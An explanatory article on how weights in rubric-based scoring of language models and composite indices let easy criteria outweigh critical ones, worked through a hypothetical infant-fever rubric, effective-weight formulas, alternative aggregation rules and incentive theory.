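# How weights in multi-criterion evaluation favour easy criteria over critical ones

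## How weighted scores work and where the weights come from

Multi-criterion evaluation means judging something on several criteria, or separate things to check, and combining the results into a single number. Teachers use it to mark essays, statistical agencies to rank countries, and AI developers to assess language models, especially on open-ended questions that have no answer key, such as requests for medical advice. The evaluator lists the criteria, gives each a weight, and adds up the weighted results. The total can be compared with a pass mark, used to rank results, or used as the reward in training, but it doesn't show which criteria produced it. An answer can get a respectable total almost entirely from criteria that nearly every answer meets, while failing the criterion that determines whether it is safe.

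### The additive score

A list of criteria with weights, written for one task or a set of tasks, is a rubric. The number that the designer assigns to a criterion is its nominal weight, usually read as a share of the total. In the simplest case a judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the additive score is

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where w is a criterion's weight, c the verdict on it and k the number of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use this formula, and they divide by the total weight so that scores stay comparable between questions whose rubrics differ in length. Many rubrics also contain penalties, which are criteria with negative weights for things an answer should not do. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for this kind of grading, then count only the positive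 weights in the denominator and cut the result off at 0 and 1.

The hypothetical rubric below is for scoring replies to a parent who writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever. A fever at that age needs urgent examination, so the designer gives the largest weight to referring the parent to emergency care.

| Criterion | Nominal weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the parent to emergency care | 10 | not met | met |
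| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 5 | met | met |
| Gives advice on fluids | 5 | met | not met |
| Lists common causes of fever | 5 | met | not met |
| Uses calm, plain language | 5 | met | not met |
| Score | 30 | 20/30 (67%) | 15/30 (50%) |

Answer A wins even though it leaves out the referral, which is the one piece of advice that matters and has twice the weight of any other criterion. This is called compensation, because success on some criteria makes up for failure on another. The referral has only a third of the total weight, and the other four criteria share the rest. B would win only if the referral's weight exceeded 15.

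When weighted scores are added, the weights act as rates of exchange between criteria, although designers usually think of them as measures of importance. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for statisticians who build country indices, describes this mismatch. If a referral has a weight of 10 and two easy criteria have weights of 5 each, meeting both easy criteria fully offsets a missed referral, even if no doctor would accept that trade.

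*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a real test case like this example, in which the user writes only "My baby has a fever." Physicians wrote two criteria for it, each with weight 5. The first calls for a referral that is urgent enough and free of wordiness that could distract the parent from seeking care. The second is met if the answer either tries to find out the missing facts that determine whether this is an emergency or covers the likely scenarios conditionally.

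### Difficulty, criticality and weight

A criterion's difficulty, criticality and weight are easily confused. Difficulty depends on the systems being tested. A criterion is easy if most of their outputs meet it (a high pass rate) and hard if few do. Difficulty changes as systems improve, and a criterion that almost every output meets is saturated. Criticality depends on the task. A criterion is critical if failing it makes the output unacceptable or nearly worthless, whatever else the output does well. The designer chooses the weight, which is the only one of the three that appears in the formula.

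A criterion can be critical or trivial regardless of how hard it is to meet. A ban on recommending a dangerous drug is critical, but it is easy to meet if models hardly ever recommend that drug. A requirement to write exactly 150 words may be hard to meet but trivial. The problem arises when a criterion that is both critical and hard is scored alongside easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contrasts a correct decision on how urgently a patient needs care with a reminder to stay hydrated. The two can earn the same reward, even though the model can't reliably do the clinical reasoning needed for the decision and can add the reminder with almost no effort.

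### Where the weights come from

Expert judgement is the most respected source of weights. The best-known example in AI is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria that clinicians wrote, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A conversation's score is the sum of the points for the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total positive points available. The benchmark score is the average of the conversation scores.

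Published descriptions of the HealthBench rule differ on whether a single conversation can score below 0. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises negative conversation scores to 0, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) allows them. If every conversation is cut off at 0, a dangerous answer with a negative sum scores no lower than an empty one.

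Other expert schemes are similar. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, rubric designers give each item up to 10 points according to its clinical and informational importance. Rao and Callison-Burch use ResearcherBench, a test of AI research assistants for which experienced AI researchers set weights from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (core finding). Makers of country indices sometimes give each expert a fixed number of points to divide among the indicators. According to the OECD, this works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because a longer list puts the experts under serious cognitive stress. Many rubrics for language models have more items than that.

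Equal weights are the usual default, and people who set weights by hand tend to drift towards them. The OECD found that most composite indicators weight every variable the same, and cautioned that this can disguise the lack of any statistical or empirical basis. Equal weighting is still a choice of weights. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives each criterion 100/n points, where n is the number of criteria that apply. With seven criteria, each is worth 14.3 points, whatever it concerns, and adding an eighth on any subject would reduce the others by 1.8 points each.

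The number of items written per category acts as a weight, even if nobody chooses it. The OECD points out that if an index groups its variables into dimensions and weights the variables equally, the dimension with the most variables counts most. If two variables measure nearly the same thing, that thing is counted twice. Expert weights do not remove the effect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* prints part of a 32-item rubric for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. When the researchers sorted the items into four groups, the items on recognising the emergency carried 59 of the 233 points (25%), while those on possible causes carried 118 (51%), because it is easier to write many items about possible causes. HealthBench also gives every conversation equal weight in its average, so a 10-point criterion makes up a third of the score in a conversation with 30 positive points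 and a tenth in one with 100.

Language models now write many rubrics, including the weights. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, and label each item by importance or as a "Pitfall", a common mistake that the answer should avoid. Their instructions for medicine define "Essential" items as critical facts or safety checks whose absence makes the response invalid. For the weighted sum, the researchers assigned each label a number by hand: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

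These weights do not enforce that definition. One medical rubric, about a patient with severe acidosis, has two Essential items, three Important ones, one Optional and one Pitfall. An answer that meets every other item but omits the safe dose, which is Essential, earns 4.3 of 5.3 points, or 81%, even though it is invalid by the rubric's own terms. Across the whole medical set, the counts of each label imply that Essential items hold about 42% of the weight, less than the other items combined.

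It is less clear whether the labels matter much in practice. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on rubrics without the importance labels, it scored 38.8% on a HealthBench subset, compared with 37.2% when the labels were included. Training on Essential items alone gave 34.9%. The researchers consider the effect of the labels minimal, but the overall score they compared is itself a weighted sum, so it doesn't show whether the model did better or worse on critical criteria.

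Some weights come from data. For a set of chemistry exams whose weights were missing, researchers recovered them by regression from the marks teaching assistants gave. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists weights that are learned from people's preferences between answers, derived from correlations among criteria, or changed during training.

### Who checks the criteria

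For a benchmark as large as HealthBench, a language model acts as the judge. It reads the conversation, the answer and a criterion, then returns a verdict, usually yes or no. Rao and Callison-Burch have the judge grade each criterion separately, because judges tend to blend criteria when they grade several at once. Judges are still imperfect. On 819 held-out decisions about students' chemistry answers, a Gemini model agreed with the human graders 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% when given five worked examples.

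*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its judge and reports that, on HealthBench's own test of judges, the model's agreement score with physicians was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average physician scored 0.65 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. Part of the judge's error therefore comes from the medical questions themselves, on which physicians do not fully agree either.

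Errors are more common on some criteria than others. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade AI research reports, the judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis but 14–15% of those about enumeration and depth. Verdicts on whether an item is present seem more dependable, and the criteria that ask for such verdicts are often the easy ones.

A judge can also return a degree of confidence instead of yes or no, which changes the criteria's effective weights even though the assigned weights stay the same. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's "reward gain" as the gap between the judge's average score for answers that truly meet it and for answers that do not. The criterion's effect on the expected total is its weight multiplied by that gap. A criterion with weight 10 and a gap of 0.4 changes the expected total by 4 points, while one with weight 5 and a gap of 0.9 changes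 it by 4.5. Rescaling every gap to the same size, the obvious fix, made the results worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion.

### Three uses of a total

People use a weighted total to decide whether a system is good enough, to rank systems, and to train a model. The distortion differs for each use.

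Whether a system is judged good enough depends on the level of its score, and easy criteria raise that level for every system. A system that always meets all four easy criteria in the fever rubric, but sends the parent to emergency care in only one case out of ten, averages 70% and clears a pass mark of 60%. Weighting cannot help much when the easy criteria alone contribute more than the pass mark. Some benchmarks avoid partial credit, for this reason or others. *InclusionMed* (2026) lists PhysicianBench, where a case counts only if every checkpoint passes, alongside HealthBench Professional, a newer relative of HealthBench that averages partial credit.

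Ranking depends only on differences, so criteria that both candidates meet cancel out of the comparison, as Fan and colleagues show. Answers A and B both explain how to take a temperature, so that criterion drops out, and A wins by 15 points to 10 on the rest. Suppose another system meets every easy criterion, as the 70% system does, but refers the parent in four cases out of ten. It averages 80% and correctly ranks higher, since the two systems differ only in referral. A rubric that gives a misleading pass can therefore still rank systems correctly. A criterion's influence on a ranking depends on its effective weight, the share of the differences between systems' totals that it accounts for, which can be far from its nominal weight.

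Training also uses score differences, but between answers from the same model. Rubric-based reinforcement learning uses the rubric score as the reward. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In their setup, the model writes a group of 16 answers to each question. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the model to make answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If A and B were the whole group, A would receive +1 and B −1, and the update would push the model away from B, the answer that advises taking the baby to hospital.

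*CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a larger group of four answers and four criteria, weighted 3, 3, 1 and 1. The answers earn 6, 4, 4 and 3 points, which become +1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15. Only the two middle answers meet the third criterion, and training discourages both. No answer meets the fourth criterion, so it provides no training signal. This can easily happen to a critical criterion. If none of the sampled answers refers the parent to emergency care, the update is the same whether the referral has weight 10 or 1,000.

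The level of the score doesn't affect the GRPO signal, although it would decide whether an answer met a pass mark. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that dividing by the total weight doesn't change the signal either, because the divisor is the same for every answer in the group. The model learns no more from a group in which every answer scores 95% than from one in which every answer scores 20%. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such ties occurred while training a model that also wrote its own rubrics. Between 27% and 32% of groups had identical rewards at the checkpoints up to step 800, and 44% did at step 1,000.

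## What the mathematics of a weighted sum shows

Answer A beat answer B in the fever example under one set of weights, but no set of positive weights prevents such results altogether. Lonkar (2026) proved this in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a paper about software that reads invoices and bank statements. Such software can transcribe nearly every character correctly and still drop a minus sign.

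### The masking proposition

Lonkar's proposition, which he calls compensatory masking, applies to evaluations that score systems from 0 to 1 on two or more criteria, one of them critical, and combine the scores using positive weights that add up to 1. It states that for any such evaluation there are two possible systems, P and Q, where P has the higher total but Q has the higher critical score.

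If the weights sum to 1 and the critical criterion has a weight w less than 1, an option that scores 0 on that criterion can still outrank one that scores above 0 on it. For example, option P scores 0 on the critical criterion and 1 on all the others, so its total is 1 − w. Option Q scores the same number b on every criterion, so its total is b. P has the higher total for any b between 0 and 1 − w.

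The two systems can be less extreme. Suppose that in the fever rubric P always meets the four easy criteria and sends the parent to emergency care in 10% of conversations, while Q meets each of the five criteria in 60% of conversations. P totals 70% and Q totals 60%.

Giving the critical criterion a larger weight, w, reduces how far P can trail on it and still win. P's advantage on the other criteria can add at most 1 − w to its total, so P can win only if it trails on the critical criterion by less than (1 − w)/w. If w is one half or less, that is practically no restriction. If w is 0.9, P can still win while trailing by up to 11 percentage points, even though the other criteria together carry only a tenth of the weight.

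The proposition shows what can happen but not how often it happens. If the systems that do best on the easy criteria also refer most reliably, the total ranks them correctly. Lonkar accepts using a total to rank systems that have already met the critical requirements, but not to decide whether they have met them.

Different patterns of verdicts can also earn the same total, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026). The fever rubric has 32 possible patterns but only seven totals. Totals of 10, 15 and 20 points can each arise with or without the referral, and 22 of the 32 patterns produce one of these totals. Only a total of 25 or 30 guarantees that the answer referred the parent to emergency care.

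### When a criterion cannot be outbid

The proof relies on scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as pass rates over many conversations, but for single answers with yes/no verdicts, a large enough weight protects a criterion. The worst case for the referral is when an answer that meets only that criterion is compared with one that meets all four easy criteria. The easy criteria are worth 20 points together, so the referral's weight must be above 20 for an answer that includes it to always beat one that doesn't. (A weight above 15 was enough for B to beat A because both explained how to take a temperature.) In general, a yes/no criterion cannot be outweighed if its weight exceeds the sum of all the others, which means more than half of the total weight.

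Two criteria cannot both have more than half the total weight, but a rubric with two critical criteria can still prevent the easy ones from outweighing either. Suppose the fever rubric also required that the answer not recommend aspirin, and gave 21 points to each critical criterion. An answer that meets both gets at least 42 points, whereas an answer that fails one gets at most 41. But success on one critical criterion can still offset failure on the other, and 41 of 62 points is 66%, enough for a pass mark of 60%. With five critical criteria at 21 points each, an answer that fails one and meets everything else gets 83%. Adding a fifth easy criterion worth 5 points would also let the easy criteria outweigh a critical one, because their total would rise from 20 to 25 points.

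*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures this as failure score retention, the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing exactly one core criterion. For the fever rubric, with the referral as the only core criterion, it is 67%. Across 60 rubrics that human experts wrote for professional and command-line tasks, the average was 95%. The experts gave the core criteria 84% of the weight in total, but divided it among many items. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, the weights also conflicted with the ranking of how essential the criteria were.

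Those figures depend on who decides which criteria are core. Aich and colleagues used a panel of five expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5, and counted a criterion as core if a majority called it essential. That is a looser standard than calling it critical, and the measure uses the core criterion with the least weight in each rubric. A 95% average therefore doesn't mean that an answer could usually fail the most important criterion and lose only 5%.

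Light criteria do not always outbid a heavier one when the weights allow it. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, studied weights such as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, where each exceeds the sum of those after it. With such weights and yes/no attributes, the heaviest attribute on which two options differ always decides between them. Şimşek fitted weighted sums to 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, business and sport. In the yes/no versions, only 17% of the fitted models had such weights, on average, but the heaviest attribute on which two options differed still gave the same decision as the full sum in 93% of comparisons. Those weights were fitted by regression to predict an outcome, so the 93% may not carry over to rubrics where designers choose the weights and the heaviest criterion is also the hardest.

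### How pass rates change a criterion's influence

A criterion's effective weight depends on how much its scores vary. Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, calculate it by splitting the variance of the totals (the average squared distance from their mean) into one part per criterion, a common method in educational testing. When the criteria are independent, a criterion with weight w contributes w² times the variance of its scores.

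A yes/no criterion with pass rate p has a mean of p. A share p of the answers lies 1 − p above the mean and a share 1 − p lies p below it, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The effective weight of criterion j is therefore

effective weight = wⱼ²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / [w₁²p₁(1 − p₁) + … + wₖ²pₖ(1 − pₖ)]

Suppose 80% of answers meet each easy criterion in the fever rubric and 2% contain the referral. The referral contributes 10² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96 to the variance of the total score. Each easy criterion contributes 5² × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4, and the four together contribute 16. The referral's effective weight is 1.96/17.96, or 11%, although its nominal weight is 33%. If half the answers contained the referral, its contribution would be 25 and its effective weight 61%.

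| Pass rate of the referral | Its effective weight if easy criteria pass 80% of the time | Its effective weight if easy criteria pass 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 11% | 50% |
| 10% | 36% | 82% |
| 50% | 61% | 93% |

Fairly easy criteria distort a ranking more than criteria that nearly every answer passes do. Criteria with an 80% pass rate still separate many answers, and those differences obscure the effect of the rare referral. At 98%, criteria separate few answers, though they still raise nearly every score.

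A designer could raise the referral's nominal weight to compensate, but a fixed nominal weight cannot keep the effective weight steady when pass rates change. With pass rates of 2% and 80%, the referral would need a nominal weight of about 20, twice the original, to reach an effective weight of one third. If the systems improved until half the answers contained the referral, the same nominal weight would give it an effective weight of 86%.

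Criteria are seldom independent. Shear and Nath's full formula adds a term for each pair of criteria, which is positive if answers that meet one tend to meet the other and negative if they tend to fail it. For a yes/no criterion, the effective weight then equals the nominal weight times p(1 − p) times the average total of the answers that meet the criterion minus the average total of those that don't, so it can be negative. Suppose the 2% of answers with a referral are short and urgent, and meet each easy criterion only 24% of the time. They average 14.8 points, while the others average 16.2, so the referral has a negative effective weight even though its nominal weight is the largest in the rubric.

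When criteria are correlated, each one's exact share of the variance depends partly on convention. Carlson (2014) showed in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* that a component's unique contribution to the variance is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated. Statistical audits also use other measures, such as the correlation ratio.

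### Criteria that everyone or no one meets

If p is 0 or 1, then p(1 − p) is 0, and so is the effective weight. NEPC, a US education policy centre, gives the example of a teacher evaluation in which classroom observations make up half the score. If every teacher gets the same observation score, the other half determines all the differences and has an effective weight of 100%. This would be true even if they all got the lowest possible observation score, although the totals would be lower.

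In GRPO training, a criterion that requires a referral gives no signal if none of the sampled answers contains one. In *CompoWorld* (2026), the signal for an answer is a sum with one term per criterion, w(b − p), rescaled by a factor that all the criteria share. Here w is the criterion's weight, b is the verdict on that answer, and p is the fraction of answers in the group that meet the criterion, so the term is zero if every answer meets it or none does.

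*RuACT* (2026) measured how common this is while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions. Across 122,768 pairings of a question with a criterion, every sampled answer met the criterion in 35.7% and none did in 25.2%, so about 61% of the pairings gave no signal. Chen and colleagues found that when a whole rubric stopped separating answers, the cause was almost always criteria that every answer met, not ones that every answer failed.

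A rare critical criterion often falls into the silent category. If 2% of answers contain the referral, a group of 16 independent answers has no referral 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶). In a group with exactly one, the weight matters a great deal, because the referral adds 9.4 points to that answer's lead over the group average. Increasing the weight makes these rare successes count for more, but doesn't make them more frequent in the sample.

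### Balanced outcomes that no weights select

A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise whatever the weights. Suppose a designer can choose among three systems that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two criteria. The balanced system is efficient, meaning that switching to either of the others improves one criterion only by worsening the other. If the first criterion has weight w and the second 1 − w, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w must be at least 0.5, so the balanced system never comes first. As the designer raises w past 0.5, the winner changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

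In the terms defined by *ParetoChat* (2026), the two extremes are supported, because each wins under some set of weights, and the balanced system is unsupported. If the balanced system scored (0.55, 0.55) instead, it would win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55, so it would be supported.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on designing mechanical structures, gives the general theorems. If all the weights are positive, the option with the best sum is always efficient. The converse holds only under a convexity condition, roughly that the efficient outcomes have no inward dent like the one at (0.45, 0.45). *CRAFT* (2026), a method for tuning prompts, attributes the result about unreachable regions to Das and Dennis (1997).

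Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested weighted sums on a curve of 10,001 possible compromises between two quantities to be minimised. For each of 99 weights from 0.01 to 0.99, the weighted sum selected an endpoint, with one quantity at its minimum and the other at its maximum. It never selected the even compromise, with both quantities at about 0.56. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found the same pattern in a reinforcement-learning task with two objectives, where training on a weighted sum converged on the two extreme solutions. A rule based on the worst shortfall found several solutions in between, but not all of them.

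These results matter less when the criteria do not conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for better software to run AI agents, scored on two objectives. On one security benchmark, only two candidates were Pareto-efficient early in the search, and by the end a single candidate was best on both objectives, so it would have had the highest weighted sum under any positive weights.

Combining two systems can raise the average scores but serve users worse. A service that sends half its questions to the (1, 0) system and half to the (0, 1) system averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.45, 0.45). But if these figures are pass rates, none of the service's answers meets both criteria, whereas the balanced system might meet both in 45% of its answers. For a parent who needs both a referral and an explanation, the balanced system could be much better. Scores averaged by criterion do not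 show how often a single answer meets both.

### Weights as rates of exchange

*Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) proves the OECD's point that weights in a sum act as rates of exchange. If a country's score on variable j falls by one unit, its total falls by wⱼ, and its score on variable r must rise by wⱼ/wᵣ to restore the total. In a sum, this rate of exchange is the same whatever the scores are.

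Munda and Nardo argue that the ratio of two weights cannot represent relative importance because it depends on the units of measurement. Suppose the designers of a sustainability index decide that €100 million of extra GDP makes up for losing one percentage point of protected species. If the index measures GDP in euros, the species weight must be 100 million times the GDP weight. If it uses GDP per person, and the equivalent exchange is €100 per person, the ratio is only 100, even though the designers consider species just as important as before. Rescaling the variables doesn't solve the problem. When Munda and Nardo expressed each value relative to the leading country's, the same exchange came out about three times larger for GDP per person than for total GDP.

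Yes/no criteria have no units, but the step from "not met" to "met" acts as one. A weight of 10 on the referral criterion corresponds to a much smaller improvement if a vague suggestion to consult a doctor is enough to meet it than if the answer must tell the parent to leave for hospital now, even though medical care is equally important under both wordings.

According to Munda and Nardo, only one method gives weights an unambiguous meaning in a sum. An expert compares two countries that differ on just two variables and adjusts one value until neither country seems better. Each comparison fixes the ratio of two weights, so N − 1 comparisons, plus the rule that the weights add up to 1, determine all N. For the fever rubric, one would ask a doctor how many easy criteria make up for a missing referral. If the doctor says two, a weight of 10 is right. If the doctor says that no number would,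 there is no ratio from which to set the weight. A weight above 20 would reproduce the doctor's choices between single answers, but only until someone lengthened the rubric.

Munda and Nardo recommend that designers who want weights to mean importance use rules that compare options in pairs, in the tradition of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, by Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, illustrates one such rule with three countries and five variables. Country A has less waste, income disparity and crime than country B, so it receives the full weight of those variables, two thirds of the total. B receives the remaining third for its higher GDP and lower unemployment. B's GDP is 80% higher than A's, but the size of the lead does not affect how much weight B receives.

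This solves the problem of units but doesn't protect a critical criterion. In the fever example, answer A would get 15 points for the three easy criteria that only it meets, B would get 10 for the referral, and they would split the 5 points for taking a temperature, so A would win 17.5 to 12.5. With yes/no criteria, a pairwise comparison of this kind always picks the same winner as the sum, because every lead on a criterion is the same size.

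### Other ways to combine the scores

The alternatives to a sum make different assumptions about how far a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. A weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores after raising each to the power of its share of the weight. The minimum is the lowest score on any criterion. A gate rejects anything that fails the critical criterion and adds up the scores of whatever passes. The table applies these alternatives to answers A and B, to systems P and Q from the masking example, and to a system R that refers the parent in 95% of conversations but never lists the common causes of fever. To pass the gate, an answer must include the referral, and a system must include it in at least 90% of its conversations.

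| | Referral | Four easy criteria | Weighted sum | Weighted geometric mean | Minimum | Gate, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 67% | 0% | 0% | rejected |
| Answer B | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| System P | 0.1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 46% | 10% | rejected |
| System Q | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 60% | rejected |
| System R | 0.95 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 77% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

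The geometric mean lets a gain on one criterion offset a loss on another, at a rate that depends on the current scores. For system P, a small gain on the referral raises the geometric mean 20 times as much as the same gain on an easy criterion, but raises the weighted sum only twice as much. That puts Q ahead of P. But as Frommann points out, a zero on any criterion makes the whole product zero, so a missing list of causes is enough to reduce the score to zero. R, which refers most reliably, comes last. For single answers with yes/no verdicts, the geometric mean shows only whether an answer meets every criterion.

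The Human Development Index, in which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) combines health, education and income, switched from an ordinary average to a geometric mean in 2010. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that the change was meant to stop treating the three as perfect substitutes. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* defends it by arguing that an improvement should count for more where a country has less. In NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), the economist Martin Ravallion agreed that perfect substitution was dubious, but objected that the new formula by itself substantially lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. UNDP still uses the geometric mean. It also implies rates of exchange between health, education and income, but these differ from country to country and are harder to see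 than a list of weights.

The minimum allows no exchange between criteria and ignores the weights. Frommann tested a version that keeps the weights. It ranks answers by their largest weighted shortfall from a perfect score, with a very small share of the ordinary sum added to break ties. Under this rule answer A has a shortfall of 10 and B has one of 5, so B wins. The referral's weight now has to exceed only the largest of the other weights, not their sum, and several critical criteria can have that protection at once. But once an answer has missed one easy criterion, missing the other three barely changes its result. The rule also ranks Q, which misses 40% of referrals and has a largest shortfall of 4, ahead of R, which never lists the causes and has a largest shortfall of 5.

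With a gate, high scores elsewhere can't make up for failing a criterion the designer names, though the other criteria can still offset one another. It is the only formula in the table that ranks B above A and R above both P and Q. The designer must name the right criteria and set a sensible threshold, since Q would have passed at 50%. A gate also makes the judge's errors more serious. If the judge overlooks a referral in a perfect answer, the sum falls from 100% to 67%, while the gate rejects the answer. In training, a gate that replaces the score with zero would give every answer the same reward in the 72% of groups without a referral, so the model would learn nothing from those groups, even about the easy criteria.

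A weighted sum suits criteria that can replace one another. A doctor might accept advice on fluids in place of a list of causes, and a constant rate of exchange describes that judgement reasonably well. Every improvement raises the total, and one mistaken verdict on an easy criterion moves it by only 17 percentage points, whereas the same mistake can take the minimum or the geometric mean from 100% to zero. The exact weights often matter little. In the yes/no versions of Şimşek's datasets, the order of the weights alone determined the sum's verdict in 87% of comparisons on average.

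## What incentive theory predicts when a score is optimised

The options in Şimşek's datasets stay the same whatever weights a designer chooses. But people who gain from a high score can change how they work to raise it, and training likewise changes a model to raise its score. Economists study such responses with principal-agent models, in which a principal who wants work done rewards an agent for measured results. The agent divides limited time and attention among tasks, partly according to the reward for each.

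### Rewarding only what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) applied incentive models to agents with several tasks. One of its examples is the dispute over tying teachers' pay to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to concentrate on basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests did not cover.

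In the model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears a personal burden that depends on all the efforts together. The principal benefits from the efforts but sees only noisy signals of them, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. Two tasks are substitutes if more effort on one makes effort on the other harder, as when both take time from the same working day, and complements if it makes effort on the other easier.

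Suppose the tests measure basic skills accurately and don't measure higher-order thinking at all. Without its terms for noise and the agent's dislike of risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward rate on basic skills becomes

rate = B₁ − dB₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, and d is the effort on higher-order thinking that the teacher drops for each extra unit on basic skills. If higher-order thinking is worth three times as much and d is a quarter, the best rate is only a quarter of what basic skills are worth. If d is a third, the best rate is zero, and above that it is negative. If the two are complements, d is negative and the rate should exceed the value of the basic skills themselves.

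Their most extreme result concerns a contractor remodelling a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and a job done without any care is worthless. The contractor will work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how to spend them. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes time spent on speed pay better than time spent on care, so the contractor stops taking care altogether. The owner therefore does best to pay a fixed fee with no bonus. This result assumes that the hours are perfectly interchangeable. If the tasks conflicted less, some bonus could be worthwhile.

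George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) examines an available measure that responds to the agent's actions differently from how true value does. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe his model as one in which the agent misallocates effort across situations and the principal responds by weakening the incentive. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) characterises a performance measure by two parameters, its distortion and its risk.

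A simple case shows how much distortion can cost. Suppose the effort on each task costs the agent half its square, noise doesn't matter, and the principal can set the overall strength of the reward freely. If v stands for the true values of the tasks and w for their weights in the measure, the largest share of the possible net benefit that the principal can obtain is

(v₁w₁ + … + vₖwₖ)² / [(v₁² + … + vₖ²)(w₁² + … + wₖ²)]

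If a critical task is worth three times as much as an easy one, weighting them 3 to 1 can yield the full benefit, and weighting them equally can yield 80% of it. The share falls to 50% if the easy task gets twice the weight of the critical one, and to 10% if the measure omits the critical task.

### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, teachers neglect what the tests can't measure. The referral in the fever rubric poses a different problem, because the judge can check for it but the model rarely produces it. To isolate the effect of difficulty, suppose an agent has one unit of effort to divide between an easy task and a critical one, both measured perfectly. Effort e on a task produces output a√e, where a is the agent's productivity at that task, so each further bit of effort adds less than the one before. The score is the weighted sum of the outputs.

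Slightly more effort on a task raises the score at a rate of wa/(2√e). If this rate were higher for one task than for the other, moving effort to it would raise the score, so the rates are equal at the best division. This makes √e proportional to wa, which gives

share of effort on task j = (wⱼaⱼ)² / [(w₁a₁)² + … + (wₖaₖ)²]

If the critical task has three times the weight of the easy one but a quarter of the productivity, wa is 0.75 for the critical task and 1 for the easy one. Their squares are 0.5625 and 1, so the critical task gets 36% of the effort. The table shows how this share changes with the critical task's weight, with the easy task's weight fixed at 1.

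| Weight of the critical task | Its share of effort | Critical output | Easy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 36% | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 5⅓ | 64% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 94% | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Giving the critical task only 36% of the effort is efficient if the weighted sum is the true goal. This division scores 1.25, whereas an equal split scores 1.24 and putting everything into the critical task scores 0.75. A principal who really valued one unit of critical output as much as three units of easy output would want most of the effort to go to the easy task, because critical output takes so much effort to produce. Low effort on a hard task therefore does not by itself show that the weights are wrong.

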